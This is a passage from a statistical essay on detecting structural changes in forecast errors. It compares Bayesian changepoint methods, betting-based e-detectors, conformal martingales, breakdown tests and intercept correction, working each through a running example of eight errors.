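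Someone who can't estimate these costs can choose an acceptable probability of a false alarm instead. If the alarm is raised only when the probability of a change reaches 95 percent, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 percent. In the simulations it was well below that limit, because the probability of a change usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. But the guarantee depends on the prior rate. Golubev and Safarian (2018) point out in *On robust stopping times for detecting changes in distribution* that a false alarm becomes almost certain if the change comes much later than the rate suggests.

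### When the size of the shift is unknown

So far the analyst has known how large the shift would be, which is rarely realistic. The expected size greatly affects the probability that a shift has happened. With a prior rate of 1 in 50, the eight errors give a 74 percent probability of a shift if the analyst expects it to be one standard deviation, and 57 percent if the analyst expects half that. If the analyst expects two standard deviations, the probability is 15 percent, the same as without any data, because errors that average about +1 are as far from 2 as from 0.

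*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) and *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems* (Fearnhead and Liu, 2007) solve this problem by estimating the size of the shift along with its date. The two teams found the method independently, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

Adams and MacKay's version tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change. The true run length is unknown, so the analyst gives each possible value a probability. In every period the run either grows by one or, if a change occurs, falls back to zero. For each possible run length, the analyst also keeps the number and average of the errors in that run, and uses them to predict the next error. When the error arrives, the analyst multiplies the probability of each run length by how probable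 the error was given that run length, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

To apply this to the eight errors, suppose that the old average is known to be zero, that the prior rate is 1 in 50, and that the average after a change is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The first seven errors add up to 6.4. If a change came just before the first error, the best estimate of the new average after seven errors is 6.4/8, or 0.8. The divisor is eight because the bell curve counts as one extra observation of zero. The eighth error, +1.4, is 2.1 times as probable under a prediction centred on 0.8 as under the old average. If the change came just before the eighth error, there are no earlier errors from which to estimate the new average, so the prediction is much vaguer and +1.4 is only 1.2 times as probable as under the old average.

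After all eight errors, these are the probabilities:

| Change came just before | Probability |
|---|---|
| Error 1 | 12% |
| Error 2 | 9% |
| Error 3 | 5% |
| Error 4 | 6% |
| Errors 5 to 8, together | 8% |
| No change | 60% |

The total probability of a change is 40 percent, compared with 74 percent for an analyst who knew the shift would be +1. Much of the difference comes from allowing for downward shifts. An analyst who could rule those out would get a little under 60 percent.

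The list of possible run lengths grows with every observation. Adams and MacKay drop run lengths whose probability has become negligible, while Fearnhead and Liu keep a limited random sample, chosen so that the added error is small.

When the size of the shift is unknown, giving an alarm once the probability of a change crosses a threshold is no longer exactly the best rule. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) describes a modification by the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Haipeng Xing that considers only changes in a recent window. A long record has so many possible dates for a change that checking them all with estimated averages would set off too many false alarms. Lai and Xing proved that their rule is close to the best possible when changes are rare.

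The analyst still has to say which shifts are plausible. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) reports simulations in which detection was slower when the expected shift was too small, and the first change also took longer to detect when the expected shift was too large. The delays were much longer when a poor prior was combined with a short baseline, which is usual for a forecaster with a handful of errors.

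### Choosing a rate for an unprecedented change

The main objection to Shiryaev's rule is that the prior rate is, as Golubev and Safarian write, "hardly known in practice". For a change that has never happened before, such as a sudden speed-up in AI progress, it is hard to see where a figure would come from. Adams and MacKay set their rates by hand. For explosions in British coal mines between 1851 and 1962, they chose, without explaining why, an average of 1,000 weeks between changes, which implies about six changes in the whole record.

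Setting the rate to zero doesn't avoid the problem. This assumes that any change came before the first observation, so the rule becomes Wald's test without restarts, which is slow to detect a change that follows a long run of sound forecasts.

A wrong rate does less harm if it is above zero, because the delay depends only on the rate's logarithm. If later errors in the example are all +1, the analyst with a rate of 1 in 50 needs four more to reach 95 percent, the one with 1 in 500 needs nine, and someone who started at 1 in 10,000 needs fifteen. People with very different priors would therefore agree within about a year if the data are monthly, but might disagree for over a decade if the data are yearly.

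The rate matters even less to someone who only needs an alarm, not a probability. Halme and Koivunen simulated Shiryaev's rule with rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, after setting the thresholds so that both versions had an average run length of 1,000. The two versions had similar delays, which were shorter than CUSUM's for most change-points, though CUSUM had the shortest delay in the worst case. Golubev and Safarian do without a rate by using CUSUM with a threshold that rises slowly over time, which limits the total probability of a false alarm. When changes are rare and the limit is strict, the average delay is nearly as short as if the rate were known. But neither approach gives a central bank the probability that its model has stopped working.

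One way to estimate the rate of breaks is to count them in similar series. If ten series, each 40 quarters long, contain eight breaks in total, the rate is 8/400, or 1 in 50 per quarter. But it is hard to decide which series are comparable and what counts as a break. If a stricter definition leaves only two breaks, the rate is 1 in 200 and, given the eight errors, the probability that a break has occurred is 39 percent instead of 74. An unprecedented change also has no close precedents, so the analyst has to use a broad class, such as all breaks in economic trends, which may not be relevant.

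Analysts can also report results for a range of rates, which is enough when every rate in the range leads to the same decision. In the example, the probability of a change runs from 20 to 96 percent, so the decision depends on the rate. Averaging over the rates gives a single figure, but that figure depends on which rates are included. With equal initial weight on 1 in 500, 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, the probability of a change is 85 percent. Without the 1 in 10 rate, it is 59 percent.

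The 85 percent is higher than the simple average of the three results because the errors are also evidence about the rate, and they raise the weight of the 1 in 10 rate from a third to 71 percent. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010), in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems*, developed this idea into a method that infers the rate from the data while using it to identify changes. Lai and Xing instead pick the rate that makes the whole record most probable. Both methods work best when the record contains many changes. At a rate of 1 in 14, there is still about a 5 percent chance of 40 quarters without a change, so a record that long with no changes only makes higher rates implausible. Across the rates that remain, the probability of a change after the eight errors ranges from almost zero to 93 percent. Estimating the rate also risks circular reasoning when the only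 apparent change is the one in dispute.

I think the most useful information is often a known cause that arrived before the errors. The rate can vary between periods, and Veeravalli and Banerjee give the general formula. Suppose the usual rate is 1 in 500, but a new law or technology arrived just before the first of the eight errors and had a 1 in 5 chance of shifting the outcomes immediately. The probability of a change then rises from 20 percent to 92 percent, or to 72 percent if the chance was 1 in 20. A known cause can also suggest the direction of the shift.

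Forecasters still have to judge how likely the cause is to have an effect, though this may be easier than judging how likely changes are in general. If nobody knows how fast the cause works, and the 1 in 5 chance is therefore spread evenly over the eight periods, the probability is about 80 percent instead of 92.

Analysts can also easily find a cause afterwards. Adams and MacKay applied their method to daily US share prices from mid-1972 to mid-1975 and marked three events on the chart: the conviction of two Watergate conspirators, the start of the oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. They used a constant rate, so the events didn't affect the calculation. But every day between the first event and the last is within five months of one of the three, so an analyst looking for a cause afterwards would almost always have found one nearby. A cause should raise the prior only as much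 as it would have before anyone saw the errors. The easiest way to ensure this is to write down, when the event happens, the cause, the expected direction and the likely delay.

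## Theory of tests that assume little about the errors

CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule both assume that the forecaster knows how errors are distributed when nothing has changed, usually as a bell curve. A forecaster with only a dozen past errors rarely knows this. Some tests assume much less, for example only that each error is as likely to be positive as negative. They treat testing as a series of bets on the next error. If nothing has changed, no gambler can expect to profit from these bets, so large winnings are evidence of a change.

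### Betting on the next error

Suppose each error has an even chance of being positive, whatever the earlier errors were. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and, before each error, bets half of their wealth on "positive" at even odds. A positive error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 and a negative one by 0.5. These factors average 1, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 dollar.

With the eight positive errors from the earlier sections, the wealth grows to 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 5.1, 7.6, 11.4, 17.1 and finally 25.6 dollars. By Ville's inequality, the probability that luck alone ever brings the wealth to b dollars is at most 1/b. The inequality comes from a 1939 doctoral thesis that, according to *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), brought betting to the forefront of modern probability theory.

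To prove the limit, suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching 20 dollars. Quitting a fair game early doesn't make it profitable, so the expected wealth is at most 1 dollar. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars with probability q, those cases contribute at least 20q dollars to the expected wealth, so q is at most 1/20. The limit covers the whole future, so the analyst can check the wealth after every error and stop at any time. The wealth passes 20 dollars at the eighth error, so the result is significant at the 5 percent level however often the analyst has looked.

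Statisticians call the gambler's running wealth an e-process. An e-process is never negative, and as long as nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the analyst stops.

A test that lets the analyst look at any time gives weaker evidence from the same errors than a test planned for one date. If the analyst had decided to test once, after exactly eight errors, the probability of eight positive ones would be 1/256, or 0.4 percent, while the gambler's 25.6 dollars only implies that it is below 3.9 percent. Seven positive errors out of eight would also be significant in a single planned test, but would leave the gambler with only 8.5 dollars. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) argues that e-processes often lose substantial power when the maximum number of observations is fixed. A forecaster who will test only once, on a date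 already set, should count the signs instead.

To watch for errors in both directions, the gambler can bet 50 cents on each direction. The gambler then has 12.80 dollars after eight positive errors and first has more than 20 dollars after the tenth.

The best stake depends on how often errors are positive after the change. In *Nonparametric e-tests of symmetry* (2022), Vovk and Wang point out that wealth from such bets is a likelihood ratio. Staking half gives the likelihood ratio of "75 percent of errors are positive" to "50 percent are positive". An analyst who doesn't know the right percentage can divide the first dollar evenly among gamblers who each stake a different fraction, covering every fraction from nothing to everything. Together the gamblers pass 20 dollars at the seventh error and have 57 after the eighth.

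### Using the sizes as well

A bet on signs treats +0.3 and +1.6 alike. If the old errors were symmetric, so that +1.6 was exactly as likely as −1.6, the gambler can stake more on large errors without knowing anything else about their distribution. One such bet multiplies the wealth by

2/(1 + e^(−2 × error))

An error of +0.3 multiplies the wealth by 1.29, an error of +1.6 multiplies it by 1.92, and an error of −1.6 multiplies it by 0.08. The eight errors turn 1 dollar into 62 dollars, and the wealth passes 20 dollars at the sixth error.

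For bell-shaped errors that shift by one standard deviation, these are the approximate numbers of errors needed to multiply the wealth by 20:

| What the gambler uses | Errors needed |
|---|---|
| Signs only, staking half | 13 |
| Signs and sizes, assuming symmetry | 9 |
| The exact distributions before and after the change | 6 |

Vovk and Wang show that for very small shifts, the best bet on the signs of the errors has an efficiency of 2/π, or about 64 percent, so it wastes roughly a third of the observations. The bet that also uses the sizes of the errors wastes almost none.

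Ignoring the sizes of the errors can also help. Vovk and Wang reanalysed Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants, in which the cross-fertilised plant was taller 13 times. A bet on the signs, averaged over different stakes, turned 1 dollar into 38.5. A similar bet that used the sizes reached only 5.1, because the two negative differences were among the largest. A forecaster whose record includes a few very large errors may do better with a test that uses only the signs.

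### When the run could have started anywhere

The gambler has 25.6 dollars after the eight errors only because the betting happened to start with the first of them. A gambler who had already bet on 40 errors, half of them positive and half negative, would have a third of a cent left and would then need 22 positive errors in a row to reach 20 dollars.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by giving the gambler one new dollar before every error. The gambler adds it to the existing wealth and bets again. With half the wealth staked each time, a positive error changes the total wealth M to

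M = 1.5 × (M + 1)

and a negative error changes it to 0.5 × (M + 1). Starting from zero, the eight errors bring M to 1.5, 3.8, 7.1, 12.2, 19.8, 31.2, 48.3 and 73.9.

The gambler has now put in eight dollars instead of one, so Ville's inequality no longer applies to the total. Shin and colleagues use a different limit to define an e-detector. While nothing has changed, its expected wealth at any stopping time is at most the expected number of periods up to then. If the alarm comes when M reaches 336, the wealth is then at least 336, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least 336 errors. That is about the same average run length as one-sided CUSUM with h = 4, but the bound holds for any distribution that makes the bets fair.

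At 74 dollars, the e-detector is far below its threshold of 336. If the positive errors continued, M would reach 112, 170, 257 and then 386, setting off the alarm at the twelfth error. The alarm comes sooner if the run starts with some wealth left over. If positive and negative errors had alternated for a long time before the run, M would be about 5 after each negative error, and the run would set off the alarm at its tenth error.

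A rule with a long average wait before a false alarm can still give false alarms early. A rule that gives one at the first error half the time, and otherwise at the 671st, also has an average run length of 336. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors can't behave like this. With a threshold of 336, the probability of a false alarm within the first t errors is at most t/336, which is 2.4 percent for eight errors and 12 percent for 40. Conversely, Ramdas proves that any rule that keeps to this kind of limit, even when the analyst decides when to stop monitoring as the data arrive, can be written as an e-detector.

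When the errors are bell-shaped and the shift really is one standard deviation, CUSUM needs 8.4 errors on average to detect it, while the e-detector that bets on the errors' signs needs about 19.

Most of this difference comes from ignoring the sizes of the errors. Shin and colleagues simulated yes-or-no data in which the probability of "yes" rose from 50 to 60 percent, which is like watching only the signs of errors that shift by a quarter of a standard deviation. At an average run length of 500, a CUSUM given both probabilities had a worst average delay of 91 observations, and a standard method that estimated the new probability from the data had a delay of 124. The e-detectors, which did not need the new probability to be specified, had delays between these two.

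*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) explains more generally why tests that assume less take longer to detect a change. When the old distribution is unknown, the shortest possible delay depends on how different the new errors are from the closest distribution that would still count as "no change". The more kinds of normal behaviour a test has to tolerate, the closer one of them is likely to be to the changed errors, and the longer detection takes. The paper also presents a detector for changes in the average of a bounded quantity, which achieves the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare.

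### Past errors as the baseline

All of these bets assume that the old errors centred on zero. If the model has always forecast too low, the gambler gets rich even though nothing has changed. Conformal test martingales, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, avoid this by comparing each new error with the earlier ones.

These tests assume that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the same errors would have been equally probable in any other order. Independent errors from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, whatever the distribution's average, spread or shape. If the errors are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to have any rank among the errors so far, from smallest to largest. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) describes how a gambler can bet on these ranks. No betting strategy is profitable on average as long as the errors are exchangeable.

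Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024), in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, work out how to bet on ranks to detect a shift in bell-shaped errors. In effect, the analyst converts each rank into the standardised error that a bell curve would have at that rank, then applies CUSUM to the results. They prove that false alarms are exactly as frequent as with ordinary CUSUM and a known baseline, so the usual thresholds apply.

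Suppose there were eight errors before the run: −1.53, −0.89, −0.49, −0.16, +0.16, +0.49, +0.89 and +1.53. The table shows the calculation for the next eight, with an allowance of 0.5. (It uses the middle of each rank. The real procedure picks a random point within the rank, which makes the bets exactly fair.)

| Error | Rank from the bottom | Rank as a standardised error | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 7th of 9 | +0.59 | 0.1 |
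| +1.3 | 9th of 10 | +1.04 | 0.6 |
| +0.4 | 6th of 11 | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| +1.6 | 12th of 12 | +1.73 | 1.4 |
| +0.9 | 10th of 13 | +0.62 | 1.5 |
| +1.1 | 11th of 14 | +0.67 | 1.6 |
| +0.3 | 6th of 15 | −0.34 | 0.8 |
| +1.4 | 14th of 16 | +1.01 | 1.3 |

The sum ends at 1.3, compared with 3.8 for the analyst who knew the baseline, partly because eight errors are a short baseline and partly because each new error joins the baseline for the next one. By the seventh error, +0.3 looks lower than usual. Vovk and colleagues call this effect decay, because the changed errors gradually come to look normal and the gambler stops winning. With 100 earlier errors, spread evenly along a bell curve, the sum would reach 3.4.

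If the change came before the first recorded error, all the errors have the same distribution, and no bet on their ranks can be expected to make money. Rank bets therefore help distinguish a change during the record from a bias that was always there. If a bet on signs makes money over a long record and a bet on ranks doesn't, the more likely explanation is that the model was biased throughout. With only a few errors, the rank bet may lack the power to detect a change.

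A change soon after the start is nearly as hard to detect. If it comes after the third error, the record differs from one without a change only in its first three entries, and waiting for more data adds nothing to those three. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that a method that limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm, whatever the distribution, can't be certain of detecting such a change, even if monitoring continues forever. (The proof excludes changes that produce errors which were impossible before.)

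A gambler who started with a single dollar and has been losing money ever since is slow to detect a late change. In one of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's examples, the delay with the older conformal method is at least about 9 percent of the length of the record before the change, so a change after 1,000 observations takes at least about 90 more to detect. They instead start new bets throughout the record, as in an e-detector, but with initial stakes that shrink and add up to one dollar. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. In simulations with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, the new method was up to about 350 times faster.

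They also prove that a version which learns how to bet from the data has almost the same delay as the best method that knows both distributions, but only as the record before the change becomes very long. I don't expect this result to help much with a baseline of eight.

*Testing exchangeability* (2021) explains that bets on ranks have an unusual restriction. The analyst may use the ranks to decide when to stop, but not the errors themselves. Someone who stops because of one shocking error loses the guarantee.

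### When errors depend on one another

A bet on signs only has to be fair given the past, so the sizes of the errors can depend on one another and their spread can change. If a financial crisis makes the errors larger in both directions, a gambler betting on signs still can't expect a profit. A gambler betting on ranks could, because several large errors close together are by themselves evidence against exchangeability.

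Autocorrelation in the signs is a problem for both. Suppose nothing has changed, but each error has the same sign as the previous one two times out of three. The probability that the next eight errors are all positive is then about 1 in 34 instead of 1 in 256. I estimate that the gambler who stakes half on "positive" every time has about a 17 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, well above the 5 percent that Ville's inequality allows for fair bets.

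The gambler can fix this by accepting worse odds. If the probability of a positive error, given the past, is never above two thirds, betting half the wealth is still no better than fair when a positive error multiplies the wealth by only 1.25. Eight positive errors then give 6 dollars, and reaching 20 dollars takes 14 in a row. With a new dollar before each error, reaching 336 dollars takes 19 in a row. The guarantee now holds under any dependence that keeps the probability within the limit of two thirds, but the analyst still has to justify that limit, usually from the same short record.

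Shin and colleagues applied this kind of limit to the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that, before any change, the team's chance of winning the next game was at most 49 percent given everything that had happened so far, though it could vary with injuries and form. With a threshold of 1,000, which corresponds to more than 12 seasons of games, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after star player LeBron James had returned to the team.

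The limit on false alarms in this example holds even if the games aren't independent, but most of the results about how quickly these methods detect a change assume that the observations after it are independent. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a theory by Tze Leung Lai that covers dependent data. The theory uses likelihood ratios that account for the dependence, and requires the average evidence per observation after the change to settle at a positive value. To use it, the analyst needs a model of how the errors depend on one another, which is difficult to estimate from a dozen errors.

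## Simulations of break tests and of forecasts that adapt

A run of eight errors in the same direction is much less surprising if each error tends to resemble the one before. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.6, an error of +1 is followed, on average, by an error of +0.6 in the next period and +0.36 in the one after.

The average of eight independent standardised errors has a variance of 1/8. If the errors are correlated, every pair adds to this variance. Eight errors contain seven pairs that are one period apart, six that are two periods apart, and so on, so the variance grows by a factor of

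1 + 2 × (7/8 × 0.6 + 6/8 × 0.6² + … + 1/8 × 0.6⁷) = 3.08

Dividing 8 by 3.08 gives an effective sample size of 2.6, so the eight errors carry as much information about the average as 2.6 independent ones. The standard deviation of the average rises from 0.354 to 1/√2.6, or 0.62. The eight errors average 0.975, so z falls from 2.76 to 1.57 and p rises from 0.003 to about 0.06.

| Correlation between successive errors | Effective sample size | z | p |
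|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2.76 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 4.7 | 2.11 | 0.017 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.57 | 0.058 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.25 | 0.105 |

With a correlation of 0.6, it takes 30 errors to learn as much as from eight independent ones.

The analyst needs older errors to estimate the correlation, because estimates from short records are too low on average. If the true correlation is 0.6, estimates from eight errors average about 0.2. The eight errors in the example give an estimate of −0.68, because high and low errors alternate around their average. An estimate that low is unlikely if the true correlation is 0.6, but it doesn't rule out a slow disturbance that raised all eight errors by about the same amount.

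The correlation can be higher than 0.6 when forecasts overlap. Suppose someone forecasts the price level a year ahead, every quarter. Each error is the sum of the surprises in the four quarters after the forecast. The next forecast's error contains three of the same four surprises, so the correlation between the two errors is 3/4. It is 1/2 for forecasts two quarters apart, 1/4 for three, and zero for forecasts a year or more apart. Eight such errors have an effective sample size of 2.4. At most two of the eight forecasts don't overlap with each other.

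Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, note that a test can allow for this correlation by using a suitable estimate of the variance. Later simulations show that this correction can also hide a real change.

### Control charts on business data

Li, Cezeaux and Yu work at the bank Capital One, where models may depend on hundreds of variables that someone has to monitor. In *Automating Data Monitoring* (2019), they simulated series of 500 points with a trend, a seasonal cycle and autocorrelated noise, and compared two ways of looking for changes from the 60th point onwards. The first was a set of control-chart rules, which give an alarm if, for example, eight points in a row fall on the same side of the centre, each more than one standard deviation away. The second was a penalised method, which fits a trend, a seasonal cycle and autocorrelation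 to the data, and adds a change-point only if it improves the fit by more than a penalty for complexity.

When there was no change, the control charts gave a false alarm in almost 100 percent of the series and the penalised method in about 20 percent. With independent errors around a constant level, the charts would give a false alarm in only about 3 percent of series this long, so their rules are not too strict in themselves. The penalised method's 20 percent is a good result for some 440 looks at the data, equivalent to one false alarm in about 2,000 points. A CUSUM with an average run length of 335 would give a false alarm in nearly three quarters of such series, even with independent errors.

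The penalised method was worse at finding small changes, detecting a jump of one unit (the standard deviation of the new noise in each period) only 50 to 60 percent of the time. The charts gave an alarm in over 90 percent of these series, but they nearly always give an alarm, so this is little evidence that they detected the jump. For jumps of five units or more, the penalised method usually gave the alarm immediately, while the charts could take seven or more points longer.

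The comparison favours the penalised method because the simulated series consist of exactly the components that it fits. Every series also had a seasonal cycle, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the charts' failure is due to autocorrelation. An analyst could remove the trend and cycle first and then apply a chart to the remaining errors, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

### Tests for a forecast breakdown

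Giacomini and Rossi define a forecast breakdown as a model forecasting significantly worse than its fit to past data would suggest. Their test subtracts the average squared error on the fitted data from the squared error of each new forecast. If the average difference is too far above zero, the test signals a breakdown.

This test finds nothing unusual about the eight errors. Their squares average 1.14, where 1 is normal and a shift of one standard deviation should give about 2. Chance alone produces an average of 1.14 or more about a third of the time. The errors are all on one side, but squaring removes their signs, and they are hardly larger than usual. In Giacomini and Rossi's simulations of a permanent shift in the mean, their test also detected the shift less often than a simple test of whether the errors average zero. However, it can detect a larger spread of errors, which the simple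 test missed.

With short records, the breakdown test gives too many false alarms. A model with k parameters, fitted to m observations, partly fits their noise. This lowers the average squared error on the old data by a fraction of about k/m and raises it on new data by about the same fraction. With two parameters and 50 observations, the gap between the old and new averages is about 8 percent of the noise variance, even though nothing has changed.

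Giacomini and Rossi simulated 5,000 data sets for each of several sample sizes, using a test that should give false alarms 5 percent of the time. With 50 old observations and 50 new ones, the false alarm rate was 11 percent for a model fitted only once. With 150 new observations and a model refitted each period to the latest 50, it was 49 percent. More new data led to more false alarms because it made the same small gap easier to detect. After they subtracted an estimate of the gap, the two rates fell to 6 and 7 percent.

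The correction didn't always work. When the simulations used actual US unemployment figures as the predictor and let the size of the noise vary, the false-alarm rate was still 26 percent in the 50-and-50 case with a single fit. An ordinary test for a structural break did far worse on these data, finding a break in every data set, because changes in unemployment triggered it even though the relationship between unemployment and the outcome hadn't changed.

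Tests of the average error also give too many false alarms when the model was fitted only once, because every forecast then contains the same estimation mistake. With 50 old observations, the usual test at the 5 percent level gave false alarms 17 percent of the time after 50 forecasts and 32 percent after 150. Multiplying the variance of the average by 1 + n/m corrects this, where n is the number of new errors and m is the number of old observations. If the model in the example was fitted to 16 old observations, the factor is 1.5, and the z of 2.76 falls to 2.25 (p = 0.012).

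### Changes too large to detect

Giacomini and Rossi's test compares errors before and after a date the analyst chooses. In *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, Perron and Yamamoto (2018) examined cases where the real change comes at another time or there are several changes. They simulated 1,000 series of 150 observations for each case and found that many tests become worse at detecting changes as the changes get larger.

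In one of their experiments, the average outcome switched between a low and a high level every 50 periods. Giacomini and Rossi's test, with the split after 40 observations and a correction for autocorrelation, detected a change in 98 percent of the series when the two levels were two standard deviations apart, in 38 percent when they were five apart, and in 2 percent when they were ten apart.

The correction for autocorrelation caused this failure. After a large shift, errors from the same period are all similar, which looks like strong autocorrelation, so the test treats them as carrying very little information. The effective sample size of 2.6 presents the same practical difficulty, because the shift inflates the estimated correlation if the analyst uses a record that includes it. Estimating the correlation from older, stable data avoids this.

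Tests can also miss a large jump because the forecasting model adapts to it. Many forecasting models use the latest outcome as a predictor. If such a model is refitted to data that include a large jump, it starts to predict that each outcome will be close to the last one. The jump then causes only one large error, not the lasting rise in errors that a test could detect. Perron and Yamamoto refitted a model each period to all the data so far. A test for a single break detected 84 percent of jumps of 2.5 standard deviations, but only 2 percent of jumps of 10 standard deviations.

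They advise using a fixed model to detect changes, even though a model that keeps updating usually forecasts better. With a fixed model, two of their tests kept improving as the changes grew. One tries many end dates for the fitting period, looks for the most likely break after each, and keeps the strongest result. The other allows for up to five breaks.

Long memory makes the problem harder. In a series with long memory, correlations fade so slowly that even distant observations resemble one another. The strength of the memory, d, runs from 0 to just under 0.5 in a stable series. The standard deviation of an average of n observations shrinks in proportion to n^(d − 0.5). Halving it takes four times as many observations if d is 0, but about 1,000 times as many if d is 0.4.

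*Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* adapts one of Perron and Yamamoto's tests to data with long memory. In simulations with 500 observations, the original test gave false alarms in 6 to 11 percent of the series instead of the intended 5 percent. The adapted version gave false alarms in 4 to 7 percent and detected more of the real shifts in the mean. The paper also shows that squared errors have longer memory when the forecasts are biased. If the error is a bias b plus a disturbance u, its square is b² + 2bu + u². The middle term has the same memory as u and vanishes only if b is zero. In the basic case, a series with d = 0.4 produces squared errors with d = 0.4 if the forecast is biased and 0.3 if it isn't.

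Structural breaks and long memory can also look alike, because both produce correlations between distant observations. Eight errors are realistically too few to tell them apart.

### Changes that the researchers chose

A simulation can show how often a test detects a given change, but not how often such changes happen. Researchers choose which changes to simulate, and their choices can affect which test looks best. Giacomini and Rossi put the end of the fitting period exactly at the first change and described this as the worst case for a forecaster. Perron and Yamamoto point out that it is also the best case for the test, because the analyst splits the data at the right date. They also caution that their own preferred test may have a smaller advantage for other kinds of change than for levels that switch back and forth, which are especially hard for tests that look for a single break.

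None of these simulations used fewer than 50 new observations in a breakdown test, and even at 50 the false-alarm rates were wrong, so I would not rely on any of these tests with only eight forecast errors. With hand calculations that use an assumed correlation and a stated baseline, the assumptions are at least clear.

### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, study how many observations from before a break a forecaster should keep. Keeping them biases the forecast towards the old conditions, but data from after the break are scarce, and a small sample makes the forecast noisy.

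The simplest case is a forecast that equals the average of past outcomes. Suppose we have 40 outcomes from before a shift and eight from after it, and we know the date of the shift. If the forecast uses only the eight new outcomes, its average squared estimation error is 1/8 of the usual error variance. If it uses all 48, the part of that error due to noise falls to 1/48 of the variance, but the forecast misses 40/48 of the shift. The two forecasts are equally accurate when the shift is 0.39 standard deviations, so it is better to ignore a smaller shift even if it is real.

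Keeping some of the old data can be better than keeping all of it or none. If the shift is 0.5, it is best to keep three old outcomes along with the eight new ones, which reduces the average squared mistake from 0.125 to 0.110. If the shift is 1, only one old outcome is worth keeping. Pesaran and Timmermann show that the choice is more complicated for models that use earlier outcomes as predictors. In small samples, these models' estimates of how persistent the series is tend to be biased, and old data can reduce this bias as well as the noise.

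In practice, the date of the break is usually uncertain. According to a review by Casini and Perron (2018), *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, one of the more reliable methods for calculating a range of plausible dates can give a range that covers the entire record if the errors are correlated, even when the break is very large. An analyst who picks the wrong date either keeps misleading data or throws away good data.

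Boot and Pick take this into account. Their test asks whether a break is large enough that using only the data after it would improve the forecast. For 48 outcomes with a break eight from the end, their results imply that the shift must exceed about 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 if the date is known. If the break comes after the first eight outcomes instead, the threshold is about 1.1. There is then little misleading data to remove, and a wrong date could cost the forecaster many good observations. (These conversions are rough, because the underlying results are for long records.)

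They applied the test to 130 monthly series on the US economy and financial markets, with forecasts from 1970 to 2015. A standard test found two to three times as many breaks as this one, which looks only for breaks that matter for forecasting. Forecasts that accounted only for these breaks were substantially more accurate, on average, than forecasts that accounted for every break the standard test found. This is good evidence that a statistically significant break is often not worth acting on, at least when acting on it means discarding all the data from before the break.

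A less drastic option is to combine the two forecasts. Boot and Pick give the forecast from recent data a weight of W/(1 + W), where W is the square of z for the difference between the old and new averages. In the example, z = 2.76 gives a weight of 88 percent and z = 1.57 gives 71 percent. In their simulations, the combination was more accurate than the forecast from recent data alone for almost every size and date of break. The weight on recent data is still too high if the analyst searched for the break date and ignores the uncertainty about it.

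### Correcting forecasts without deciding what happened

Some methods adapt whether or not there has been a break. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied one of them, intercept correction, which adds recent errors to the next forecast. For the eight errors, the analyst would add their average, 0.975. This helps equally whether the world has changed or the model was always biased, so the analyst doesn't have to distinguish the two.

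If the errors were only noise, the correction makes the forecasts worse. A sound model has an average squared error of 1 without the correction, and adding 0.975 to every forecast raises this to 1 + 0.975², or 1.95. A smaller correction raises it less. The table assumes either a shift of exactly +1 or no change. Its last two columns use the shift probabilities from Shiryaev's rule, with prior rates of 1 in 500 and 1 in 50.

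| Added to the forecast | Average squared error after a shift of +1 | If nothing changed | If a shift has probability 20% | If it has probability 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| 0.20 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.48 |
| 0.49 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.19 |
| 0.975 | 1.00 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.25 |

The best correction is the probability of a shift times its size, so an analyst who thinks a shift of size 1 has a 20 percent probability should add 0.20 to the forecast. Adding half the average error is reasonable for someone who has no idea of the probability, since the result is about the same whether or not a shift has happened.

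If forecast errors are autocorrelated, the correction should fade over time. With a correlation of 0.6 and a last error of +1.4, the next three errors should average +0.84, +0.50 and +0.30. A permanent correction of 0.975 would improve the next two forecasts but make the later ones worse.

Correcting by only the latest error is much noisier. With a sound model and independent errors, always doing this doubles the average squared error from 1 to 2. After a shift of one standard deviation it is also 2, the same as without correction, so the method helps only with larger shifts. Always adding the average of the last eight errors raises the average squared error of a sound model by just 12.5 percent. That increase is an average over many runs, while the 1.95 in the table is the average squared error after a run as extreme as this one.

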